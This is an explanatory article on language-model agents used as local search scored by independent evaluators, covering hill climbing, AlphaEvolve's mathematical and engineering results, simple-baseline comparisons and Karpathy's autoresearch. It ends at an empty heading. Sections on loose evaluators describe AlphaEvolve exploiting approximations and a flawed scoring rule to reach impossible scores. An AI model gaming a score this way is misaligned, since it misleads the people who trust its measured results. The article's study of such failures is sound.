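# Language model agents as local search: progress where an independent evaluator keeps the score

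## How a search with an independent evaluator works

Local search starts with a solution, however poor, and improves it through repeated changes, keeping those that score better. Engineers have long used it for problems where nobody can write down the best answer directly, such as planning delivery routes or placing components on a chip. In recent years, they have used large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text and computer code, to suggest the changes. In many of the best-known results from such systems, the model suggested a change, ordinary software measured the outcome, and the change was kept or discarded based on that measurement.

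### The loop

Every search of this sort uses an objective function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible solution. The search tries to maximize or minimize that number. The program or procedure that computes it is the evaluator. If the aim is a faster program, the evaluator can be a timer.

The search keeps an incumbent, usually the best solution it has accepted so far. In each round, a proposer produces a changed version of the incumbent, called the candidate, and the evaluator scores it. An acceptance rule compares the candidate's score with the incumbent's and either replaces the incumbent with the candidate or discards the candidate. The next round starts from the resulting incumbent. The search stops when it has used up its evaluation budget, which limits the number or total cost of evaluations.

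The search doesn't need a formula for the objective function, only a way to obtain its value, so researchers call this "black-box" optimisation. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models on such problems, counts only evaluations against the budget. It doesn't count the model's own computation, the code it runs or the tools it calls. This suits problems in which one evaluation means training a neural network, but it favours language models wherever evaluations take few resources and the model uses most of them.

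The simplest acceptance rule, called hill climbing or greedy search, keeps a candidate only if it scores higher than the incumbent. The incumbent's score therefore never falls, but the search can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that every small change makes worse even though a much better one exists further away. Simulated annealing can escape a local optimum because it sometimes accepts a worse candidate. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) gives the standard formula for maximizing a score, which accepts a worse candidate with probability exp((M′ − M)/T), where M′ is the candidate's score, M is the incumbent's, and T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. A candidate that scores 0.02 lower than the incumbent is accepted about 37% of the time at T = 0.02, and less than 2% of the time at T = 0.005. Simulated annealing has to store the best solution it has found separately,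 since the incumbent may be worse.

### Two circles in a square

A problem small enough to check by hand illustrates the loop. The task is to place two equal circles in a square of side 1, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evaluator checks that both circles lie inside the square and that their centres are at least as far apart as the sum of their radii. If both conditions hold, it returns that sum; otherwise it marks the arrangement invalid.

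| Radius of each circle | Centres | Distance between centres | Sum of radii | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75) | 0.707 | 0.50 | first incumbent |
| 0.28 | (0.28, 0.28) and (0.72, 0.72) | 0.622 | 0.56 | accepted |
| 0.30 | (0.30, 0.30) and (0.70, 0.70) | 0.566 | 0.60 | rejected, the circles overlap |
| 0.29 | (0.29, 0.29) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0.594 | 0.58 | accepted |

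The last step leaves little room for improvement. If the two radii add up to s, the centres can be at most 1 − s apart horizontally and vertically, and so at most √2(1 − s) apart overall. They must also be at least s apart to avoid overlap, so s ≤ √2(1 − s), which gives s ≤ 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*, an online table of records, lists the same value to twelve decimals. The record for 26 circles rose as recently as July 2026, and that case has become a standard test for systems such as AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's agent for improving programs.

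A greedy search that changes one number at a time can get stuck with only two circles, each of radius 0.25, centred side by side at (0.25, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.5). Enlarging either circle pushes it through a wall. Sliding one up or down is legal but leaves the score at 0.50, so a rule that requires strict improvement rejects the move. To escape, the search must shift both circles towards opposite corners and enlarge them in the same step. For example, circles of radius 0.26 centred at (0.26, 0.30) and (0.74, 0.70) fit and score 0.52. Where a search gets stuck therefore depends on the changes its proposer can make, as well as on the problem.

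### What a language model adds as proposer

A classical proposer alters the incumbent at random or by a fixed numerical recipe. A language model can propose a change in a single reply, but most of the systems discussed here are agents. The programmer Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model writes a request, such as to run a program, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This text serves as a short-term memory of earlier steps.

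Chen and colleagues measured how much this freedom helps. They tested the same model on the same problems, with the same budget, in two setups. In the first, the model saw the history of scores and could only name the next candidate. In the second, it could write code, analyse past results and build its own tools in a workspace before submitting anything. The second setup scored higher in all five families of problems, by 30.3% on average, with the largest gain in molecular design.

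The model helps partly by making informed guesses. A model trained on thousands of accounts of how people train neural networks rarely suggests settings that are widely known to fail. Li had an agent tune 16 settings for training an image classifier and compared it with random search. Of 30 random trials, 60% collapsed to an accuracy below 15%; none of the agent's roughly 25 did. On this task, the model's knowledge reduced wasted trials but did little to improve the final classifier. The best random trial reached 85.5% accuracy on test images, while the agent's three runs averaged 85.2% and peaked at 85.8%.

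The other part is the model's ability to read feedback. A classical optimiser receives only a number, whereas a language model can also use a compiler error about line 40 or a profile of where a program spends its time. In *optimize_anything*, Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran their search system with and without such diagnostics. On kernels, small programs for graphics processors, 32.3% of results ran at least 1.1 times as fast as the standard version when the model received the diagnostics, compared with 12.9% when it received only the score. In packing 26 circles, the search with only the score reached about 94% of the value it reached with full feedback. The two-circle problem suggests why diagnostics help. The proposer can use "the circles overlap by 0.034" to estimate roughly how large a correction to make, which it can't do with "invalid".

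Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, express the difference between the two sorts of proposer formally. In both, a function q produces the next candidate x, and the evaluator returns a signal y. For a classical optimiser,

xₖ₊₁ = q(θₖ), with θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁).

Here θₖ is the optimiser's internal state after k rounds, and U is the rule that revises it after each result. In CMA-ES, a widely used method, the state describes a cloud of likely solutions by its centre, size and shape, and the scores move and reshape the cloud. For a language model agent,

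xₖ₊₁ = q(θ, cₖ), with cₖ₊₁ = π(cₖ, xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁).

θ no longer has an index because it now stands for the model's weights, which were set in training and stay fixed throughout the search. The context c, the text that holds earlier candidates and their results, changes during the search, and the surrounding software π decides what goes into it. A classical optimiser starts with no knowledge of the task and adjusts to the results as they come in. An agent can guess well in the first round, but feedback changes only what the model reads, not how it interprets it. Redko and colleagues found that agents were weakest where their training had prepared them least.

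Developers can also use a score to change the model's weights through reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely in future. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this lasting change from the effect of a reward in a search, which guides work on one problem without changing the model. What an agent discovers while working on one program is therefore not available when it starts the next, unless someone saves its notes.

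### Other ways to spend the same evaluations

The most obvious alternative to local search is independent sampling. This means asking the model for many complete solutions from scratch, scoring them all and keeping the best, so no result influences the next attempt. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this approach. The task was to write the code that determines what a learning program observes in a simulated world and what earns it a reward. On two grid-world puzzles, 30 independent samples led to average success rates of 2.1% and 0.8%, while the best designs from an evaluate-and-refine loop reached 97% and 76%. Comparing an average with a best result exaggerates the gap, but even the best of the 30 samples scored far below the loop's best design on both puzzles.

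Local search follows a single line of changes. Tree search keeps earlier versions in a tree and can return to any of them, typically choosing a branch by balancing how well it has scored against how little the search has explored it. Population search keeps many solutions at once and builds new candidates from several of them, so it can combine good ideas from different solutions. Tree and population search both help avoid getting stuck, but they use some evaluations on solutions that are not currently the best.

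Whether tree search is worth using instead of greedy search depends on the task and the number of evaluations available. *Evaluator-in-the-Loop Monte Carlo Tree Search via LLM Agents for Motif Scaffolding* (2026), a study of protein design, compared the two using the same model and evaluator, with 100 evaluations per task for each. Greedy search improved early and then largely levelled off, while tree search kept improving.

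The results were less clear in *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), which compared six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks. Each agent had the same model, the same code editor and 100 steps, so only the search strategy differed. The main measure was improvement over a starting program, expressed for most tasks as a share of the range from worst to best possible score. A plain hill-climber averaged 0.192, the best tree search 0.193, a population search 0.151 and another tree search 0.132. The hill-climber did best on tasks where many small changes helped and dropped to sixth place where few did. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts greedily and branches out once progress stalls, and it averaged 0.208. They tested it on the same 18 tasks that had given rise to the idea, so its lead still needs to be confirmed on new ones.

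### Who keeps the score

The circle evaluator only does arithmetic, and it gives an arrangement the same score regardless of who or what proposed it. It is an independent criterion because its score does not depend on the judgement of the model under test. The alternative is to have the model rate its own solution. Wei and colleagues describe several tree-search systems that do this because their builders then don't have to make a separate evaluator.

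*Let's Revise Step-by-Step*, by Lyu, Huang and colleagues, shows how a language model's grades can mislead a search. The problem was to fill a knapsack of limited capacity with the most valuable set of items. One program took items in order of value per unit of weight, a quick method that does not always find the best set. Another used a sound method but contained a small bug. A language model gave the first program 7 out of 10 and the second 5. A search guided by those grades would have kept refining the wrong approach.

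Both programs failed every test case, so the results were accurate but gave the search no guidance. Programming problems of this kind often come with only two or three visible tests, so the pass rate tends to be either 0% or 100%. A pass-or-fail result can be reliable without showing which of two failing candidates is better. If the circle evaluator had reported only whether the sum of the radii exceeded 0.58, the arrangements scoring 0.50 and 0.56 would have received the same result. Lyu and colleagues addressed this by training a separate model to estimate the fewest revisions a program needs to become correct. These estimates are used to rank candidates with the same test results, and a program that passes the visible tests always ranks above one that fails them.

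For some aims, no program can compute a score, but a model can rate the results instead. Agrawal and colleagues had their system draw pictures, including one of a pelican riding a bicycle, and a vision model rated them. The pelican's rating rose from 0.330 for a first attempt to 0.726. Five people compared the optimised pictures with first attempts and unanimously preferred the optimised ones, so the model's ratings agreed with human preferences, though on only four pictures.

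A criterion can be independent of the model and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the circle evaluator did not check for overlap. It would still be plain arithmetic, independent of any model, but it would give 0.60 to the arrangement in the third row of the table, more than any legal arrangement can score. Hill climbing would continue until it reached two circles of radius 0.5, one exactly on top of the other, with a score of 1.00. This is score gaming, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the evaluator's designers wanted to measure. A search can do this without any intention to cheat, because it keeps whatever scores higher.

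Real evaluators have subtler gaps. Chen and colleagues evaluate database configurations with a learned surrogate, a statistical model that stands in for the real system, so a configuration may score well but perform poorly on a working server. In Lyu and colleagues' programming tasks, a program can pass every visible test but fail the private tests that define correctness.

The usual safeguard is a held-out test, which measures a solution on data or conditions that the search could not access or use for selection. Zou and colleagues let each agent see only validation scores, then ran its best program once on data they had kept back. Li also hid the test data from the proposer. Such a test can show that a solution works only on the cases used in the search, but it will not reveal a mistake in the scoring rule itself. For example, without the overlap check, the circle evaluator would overrate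 arrangements of 300 circles as readily as arrangements of two.

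## Mathematical constructions: AlphaEvolve and simpler searches

Many open problems in mathematics involve finding an object that is as large, dense or economical as possible, such as the densest packing of circles in a square or the largest set of points with no three in a line. A better object is progress even if nobody can yet explain why it is better. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied a language model to such problems. The model rewrote a short program, ordinary software ran the program and scored the object it built, and the better programs went back to the model to be rewritten again. FunSearch found new sets of points with no three in a line and better rules for packing items into bins.

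A conventional local search changes the object directly, whereas FunSearch changed the program that builds it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the problem of finding a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles or loops of four. A conventional search adds and removes links one at a time, and it can get stuck in countless irregular networks, many of which may be impossible to describe with a short program. The best network is highly regular, so a short program can generate it. A search among short programs therefore favours regular objects and often needs thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates, though each one takes far more computation because a language model has to write it.

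*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, May 2025) introduced the successor to FunSearch. FunSearch changed one Python function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve changes files of several hundred lines in any programming language, and it needs only thousands of samples from much stronger models. An evaluation in FunSearch had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor, while one in AlphaEvolve can run for hours on many.

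### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator. Comment lines in the program mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change. The rest of the program stays fixed and connects those blocks to the evaluator. The starting code has to run, but it can be as simple as a function that returns a constant.

In each round, the software builds a prompt containing an earlier program to improve and several others as inspiration, along with their scores. It adds general instructions and whatever the user thinks may help, such as equations, advice or whole research papers.

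The model outputs edits that quote the exact lines to remove and give their replacements, so it can change a long file without rewriting it. For short programs, it can rewrite the whole program instead. Novikov and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

The evaluator then tests each new program in stages, starting with a small, easy test. Only programs that do well enough go on to harder tests, which saves much of the computation needed for evaluation. The user can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to program, such as simplicity, but the search then no longer relies only on an independent criterion.

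Finally, the program and its scores go into a database. This makes AlphaEvolve a population search, and the database has to preserve variety as well as high scores. Its design draws on two older methods. One keeps the best program of each of several types, so an unusual program can survive despite a modest score. The other divides the population into "islands" that develop separately.

For mathematical problems, the evolving program is usually a search algorithm. It receives the best construction found so far, has a fixed time to improve it, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds, and is scored on the best construction it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a fast conventional search through millions of constructions. Programs that make large, rough improvements tend to score best early on and to be overtaken later by programs that make fine adjustments.

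### Uses in engineering

Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own computer systems, where the evaluator is typically a simulator or a timer. One task was to improve Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve could change only the formula that ranks the machines able to run a job, so a poor formula could waste capacity but not send a job to an unsuitable machine. A simulator scored each formula on past workloads, and engineers then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used. Google then introduced the winning formula across its data centres, where it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise have stood idle.

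In another task, AlphaEvolve changed the rule a program uses to divide large matrix multiplications into blocks. Half of the matrix shapes collected from users guided the search, and the other half was held out for testing. The program ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the rule experts had designed, and the change cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips and lists users outside the company. AlphaEvolve's changes to Spanner, a Google database, reduced the extra data written to storage by 20%. After it improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing data, errors in detecting genetic variants fell by 30%. The logistics company FM Logistic obtained routes 10.4% more efficient than its earlier optimised ones. These results are measured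 against existing systems or earlier methods, so they do not show whether a simpler search would have achieved as much for the same money.

### Why a construction is easy to check

Once a mathematical construction passes a complete check, it stays valid, whereas an engineering result can fail when workloads change. Placing 26 circles in a unit square requires choosing 78 numbers, two coordinates and a radius for each circle. The evaluator checks 104 distances to the walls and 325 pairs of circles for overlap, then adds up the radii. AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum from 2.634 to 2.6358, a gain of less than 0.1%. Others soon improved the sum in later decimal places, and a short new run of AlphaEvolve then beat their results. Georgiev and colleagues comment that further gains on this problem depend largely on how much computation people are willing to use.

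The most famous of AlphaEvolve's constructions is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices, A and B. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a shortcut that reduces this to 49. Methods of this type first form R products,

mᵣ = (Σ uᵣ,ᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ) × (Σ vᵣ,ₖₗ bₖₗ),

and then obtain each entry of the answer as a weighted sum of those products, with weights w. The method consists entirely of the coefficients u, v and w. It is correct if, for every choice of one entry from A, one from B and one from the answer, the sum Σᵣ u·v·w equals 1 where the schoolbook formula contains that combination and 0 where it doesn't. Each matrix has 16 entries, so there are 16³ = 4,096 equations to check, however hard it was to find the coefficients.

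AlphaEvolve started from a standard numerical optimiser, which computed the coefficients, and rewrote how it chose its starting values, measured its error and adjusted its guesses. The evaluator ran each version from several random starts. It recorded the smallest number of multiplications reached and the share of starts that reached it, so the search could detect improvements even when the smallest number did not fall. It also rounded each coefficient to a whole or half number, which removed any numerical error. The resulting method uses 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers.

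For 56 years, Strassen's 49 multiplications had been the record for methods of this form over the real and complex numbers. Other methods used fewer multiplications, but because they lacked this form, nobody could apply them repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices. Applied twice, the new method multiplies 16 by 16 matrices with 48² = 2,304 multiplications instead of 49² = 2,401.

A construction shows that a result is achievable but doesn't prove that it is the best possible. The 48-multiplication method, for example, does not rule out a method with 47. AlphaEvolve also found an arrangement of 593 non-overlapping spheres that touch a central sphere of equal size in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record, but the best proven upper limit is 868.

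### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported failures as well as successes. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

The 36 matches are hard to interpret. Some of the problems already had proven best answers, so no system could do better than match them. For several classical inequalities, AlphaEvolve proposed the right function within a round or two. In *math discovery at scale*, a blog post about the study, Tao (2025) writes that the team had to disguise such problems before the system would try anything else. In these cases, the model was probably recalling the literature more than searching.

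Some of AlphaEvolve's improvements were later surpassed. On a problem that compares the sums and differences of whole numbers, it raised a bound from 1.14465 to 1.1584. Mathematicians then reached 1.173077 with methods closer to those behind the original bound.

AlphaEvolve's clearest advantage was saving time. Setting up a problem took a few hours at most on average. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have matched any single result in a few months, but that his team, who were not experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two.

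Sometimes the winning program was more valuable than its score. In October 2025, a group of mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for pairs of permutations that scored high on a certain measure of complexity. It produced about 50 lines of code, which the mathematicians noticed shrank to about five when the number of permuted items was a power of two. When they studied those cases, they found large, many-dimensional cubes that were previously unknown. The evaluator did not measure cubes, so this discovery depended on people reading the program.

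### What the experts supplied

The mathematicians chose the problems, wrote the evaluators and often gave advice. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when used by someone who knew the subject. Several experiments show that a hint could make a large difference.

In one problem, the goal is to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The score is the square of the set's size, divided by n, and lower is better. Without help, AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571. After the mathematicians on the team gave it code for a classical family of such sets, it lowered the record to 2.6390, building mainly on that family.

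In a second case, the team gave AlphaEvolve only the size of a known answer. The task was to find small sets of points, called Nikodym sets, in a plane with q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that were only about q log q points smaller than the whole plane. The team then told it that a saving of about q^(3/2) points was possible, which is much more when q is large. Its results improved at once, and it eventually found several constructions with a saving of that size. A researcher working on an open problem would not have this information.

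Advice did not always bring the search close to the best answer. In a problem about sequences of plus and minus ones, where the longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms, AlphaEvolve reached 200 terms unaided and 380 after the team suggested a type of sequence to try.

### How the search exploited loose evaluators

These problems have exact definitions, but their evaluators often use approximations, and AlphaEvolve repeatedly exploited the difference. In the study's first problem, the evaluator estimated an integral from a limited number of sample points. The search always ended with wildly irregular functions that made the estimate inaccurate and received impossibly high scores.

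Tao describes a similar failure in geometry. The team wanted a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Computers store most decimals inexactly, so the evaluator accepted distances that agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve placed many corners in almost the same spot, which made their distances indistinguishable. Tao recommends using exact arithmetic, or tracking the largest possible error and scoring the worst case. When the team searched for the largest sofa that can turn a corner in a corridor, they counted only the parts that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement.

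Another failure came from a mistake in the scoring rule, on a problem whose answer was already known. The team asked for 100 networks that together would show how few triangles are possible at each density of links. The evaluator plotted each network as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimise. The true curve bulges upwards between certain densities, so a straight line can pass below it, through combinations of density and triangle count that no network can achieve. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to exploit this and scored better than the proven optimum, which exposed the error. An open problem would have had no proven optimum to compare against. The team replaced the straight lines with ones that can never fall below the true curve, and the search then converged to the correct answer.

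### Simple searches with the same budget

AlphaEvolve's results do not show which of its parts are necessary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two very simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The first method was independent sampling. The second, sequential sampling, generated ten batches of 20 programs and then started again. Before each batch after the first, it showed the model three random programs from the previous batch that had run successfully, along with their scores. The software did not favour high-scoring programs until it picked the overall winner.

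The main test used nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. Each method had $20 per problem for model calls, used models from the Gemini 2.5 family and received the same prompt, which contained little expert knowledge. Robert Lange, the first author of the ShinkaEvolve paper, helped with that system's runs. For its own results, AlphaEvolve had an unknown but probably much larger budget and a setup with more expert knowledge.

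| Problem (better direction) | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.88922 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
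| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance, 16 points (lower) | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
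| 26 circles in a square (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The simple methods also took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they could run many programs at once.

Sequential sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four problems. On the other five, it fell short even of the records from before AlphaEvolve. Its 438 to 402 win over ShinkaEvolve on touching spheres means little, since both were far below the earlier record of 592. The table shows that, with a budget of 20 dollars, ShinkaEvolve's added complexity brought no clear advantage, but this isn't evidence that a simple loop on the same budget can replace AlphaEvolve on hard problems.

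Gideoni and colleagues also tested the effect of expert hints on circle packing. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt gives the best known sum, suggests larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and names suitable optimisation software. All three runs with that prompt reached ShinkaEvolve's published result, compared with one of the three runs with the plainer prompt. Six runs are weak evidence, because even if the hints had no effect, there would be a one in five chance that the four successes included all three hinted runs.

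The same hints lowered the simple methods' scores, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers had written the prompt to correct that system's typical errors. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when both methods get the same prompt.

### How the formulation sets the ceiling

All four methods in the table reached exactly 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality. This problem concerns a function f and its Fourier transform, which describes f as a mixture of waves. A(f) is the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. The aim is to make the product of A(f) and the same quantity for the transform as small as possible. The search could choose only functions of the form

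f(x) = [α₀H₀(z) + α₁H₄(z) + α₂H₈(z) + α₃H₁₂(z)] · exp(−πx²), with z = √(2π)·x,

where the H's are fixed polynomials called Hermite polynomials and the α's are the numbers to choose. The best function of this form has some definite score, and no search restricted to the form can beat it.

Gideoni and colleagues extended the sum from α₃ to α₇. Setting the new coefficients to zero gives back every function allowed before, so the best possible score can only stay the same or improve. They also rescaled the polynomials, because the leading coefficient of Hₙ is 2ⁿ, about 270 million for H₂₈, and such large numbers cause rounding errors. With the new formulation and the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3482. Search within the old formulation had lowered the mathematicians' bound by 0.0002, and the new formulation lowered it by another 0.0039.

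Other formulations gave far better results:

| Functions considered | Who or what found the bound | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hermite polynomials up to α₃ | mathematicians | 0.3523 |
| Hermite polynomials up to α₃ | AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods | 0.3521 |
| Rescaled Hermite polynomials up to α₇ | ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods | 0.3482 |
| Laguerre polynomials | mathematicians | 0.32831 |
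| Laguerre polynomials, 12 adjustable roots | AlphaEvolve | 0.3216 |
| A different approach, unpublished | the mathematicians Cohn, de Laat and Gonçalves | 0.3102 |

Mathematicians had already gone well below 0.3521 by choosing another family of functions. When Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve that family, it improved on the mathematicians' result but did not reach 0.3102. They suspect that the best function is not as smooth as their setup assumed, in which case more searching within that setup would not find it.

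Restricting a problem has the opposite effect. When Gideoni and colleagues capped each circle's radius at 0.1, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods stopped at 2.514. In all these experiments, people chose the formulation and the systems searched within it.

### Agent scaffolds and programming contests

Gideoni and colleagues also tried tasks with less exact scores. One was to design a scaffold, a program that calls a language model several times and combines its answers, for questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Running a scaffold on the questions typically costs between one and ten dollars, so each search could test only a few dozen scaffolds. Each scaffold answered the 30 questions from the 2024 AIME three times, so its score was based on 90 answers and varied considerably by luck.

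The searches tended to select scaffolds that had scored well by luck. On the 2025 questions, accuracy fell by more than 10% for the scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve, from an older system called ADAS and from independent sampling. It fell by only about 5% for a majority vote, which takes the most common of the model's five or ten answers to the same question. The majority vote, which involved no search, beat every scaffold the searches had chosen. When Gideoni and colleagues repeated the tests ten times, they found no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the one from independent sampling. They then tested the most promising scaffolds from independent sampling more thoroughly before choosing one, and it did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

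Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions, with 24 hours for each. Independent sampling did so in two. Programs for these tasks almost never ran on the first attempt, so both simple methods needed an extra step in which the model read error messages and repaired its code. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten difficult optimisation problems, with 50 programs per method.

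### The case for elaborate search

Defenders of elaborate systems can point out that 20 dollars is a small budget. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication and touching spheres with individual parts switched off. The results were clearly worse when the model received the same starting program every time. In that version the model could not build on earlier programs, as it can with sequential sampling. The test shows that learning from earlier attempts helps, but not how much AlphaEvolve's rules for choosing among them contribute.

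Gideoni and colleagues reply that ShinkaEvolve's published circle-packing run cost only about 12 dollars. They also cite a study in which a very simple loop competed well with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. The loop in that study searched for machine-checked proofs, so the result may not apply to constructions.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) report a larger comparison in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They ran three evolutionary systems 40 times on each of five tasks and compared them with a pool of 8,000 independent samples per task. Many studies give each method the same number of programs, which favours evolution because its prompts contain earlier programs, so each new program uses about six times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an independent sample. Oved and colleagues gave both sides the same number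 of tokens and removed programs that had gamed the score. Evolution then led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and was slightly behind in one of them.

Evolution led by 23% to 28% in the other three combinations. All three involved the Heilbronn triangle problem, where the aim is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues explain that a good program for this problem can keep improving through many edits, while on the other tasks starting afresh works almost as well. These leads may be underestimates, since the evolutionary runs were still improving when the comparison stopped and independent sampling had nearly levelled off.

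A search that builds on its earlier work can therefore do better on harder problems, but it need not be elaborate. In Gideoni and colleagues' experiment on Heilbronn triangles, sequential sampling scored 0.0365, ahead of ShinkaEvolve at 0.0356 and independent sampling at 0.0334. Oved and colleagues did not test a simple sequential method, so we can't tell from their study how much of evolution's lead came from its more complicated parts.

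Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem in the main test, and a single run can be lucky or unlucky. Repetition was expensive, since running all three methods cost more than 70 dollars a problem. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), a companion paper from Oved's group, found that the ranking of three evolutionary systems changed with the budget. On one task, the system that came last with a single run came first when the researchers took the best of 40. Repeating the ShinkaEvolve runs could raise or lower the score of six problems out of nine.

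## Training a small language model overnight: autoresearch

Autoresearch, a short Python project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, lets a coding agent work overnight to improve the program that trains a small language model. An exact evaluator gives a mathematical construction the same score every time, but training a neural network involves random numbers, so running the same code twice gives slightly different scores. A search that compares single runs will therefore sometimes keep a change that had no effect.

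### Three files and a five-minute limit

Autoresearch has three main files. The first, prepare.py, supplies the data and contains the evaluator, and the agent may not change it. The second, train.py, contains the model and the code that trains it. The agent may change anything in this file, from the number of layers to the rule that adjusts the model's weights. The third, program.md, contains instructions that a person writes in plain English.

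The agent first runs train.py unchanged to get a baseline score. It then hill climbs, training a new model for five minutes after each edit and keeping the edit if the score improves by any amount. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 a night. According to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, an online lesson, the instructions do, however, tell the agent to reject a small gain that makes the code much uglier, which the agent must judge for itself.

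Every run lasts five minutes, so the score depends partly on training speed. A larger model may learn more from each example but process fewer of them in that time. The best settings therefore depend on the hardware. In a version of autoresearch for Apple computers, some changes that helped on a Mac Mini did not help as much on more powerful machines.

### Bits per byte

The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text that it did not train on. A language model divides text into tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. If the true next token had probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p. The evaluator adds up the losses ℓᵢ over about 21 million tokens and divides by the number of bytes bᵢ that those tokens occupy:

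val_bpb = Σ ℓᵢ / (ln 2 · Σ bᵢ).

The factor ln 2 converts the result to bits, and a lower score is better. An English letter normally takes one byte, or eight bits, so a model that scores 1 could in principle compress English text to about an eighth of its size.

Measuring loss in bits per byte keeps scores comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a four-byte word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16. Its loss is 4 bits per token, or 1 bit per byte. Another model splits the same word into two tokens of two bytes and gives each a probability of 1/4. Its loss is 2 bits per token but still 1 bit per byte, because both models gave the whole word the same probability.

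### What the agent found

In one logged run on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, the score fell 2.8%, from 0.997900 to 0.969686. The agent ran 126 experiments in about 10.5 hours. It kept 23 changes and discarded 102, and one experiment crashed. The agent had started by applying the best changes from an earlier run of 89 experiments, which had reached 0.9773, so part of the gain came from that run.

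One of the largest gains came from halving the batch, the amount of text the model processes before each update to its weights. Smaller batches allow more updates in five minutes. The agent also improved the model by changing its depth to nine layers at about the same width and altering how it encodes the position of each token. It helped, too, to make the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, learn faster and to add a little weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. All of these changes are adjustments to known techniques.

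Two changes that had looked promising in one session failed to help in a later one. One was raising the learning rate gradually during the first 5% of training. The other was changing the random seed, the number that determines which random numbers a program draws. Any gain from a new seed is due to chance, so it isn't progress even if the search keeps it.

### Did the gains carry over?

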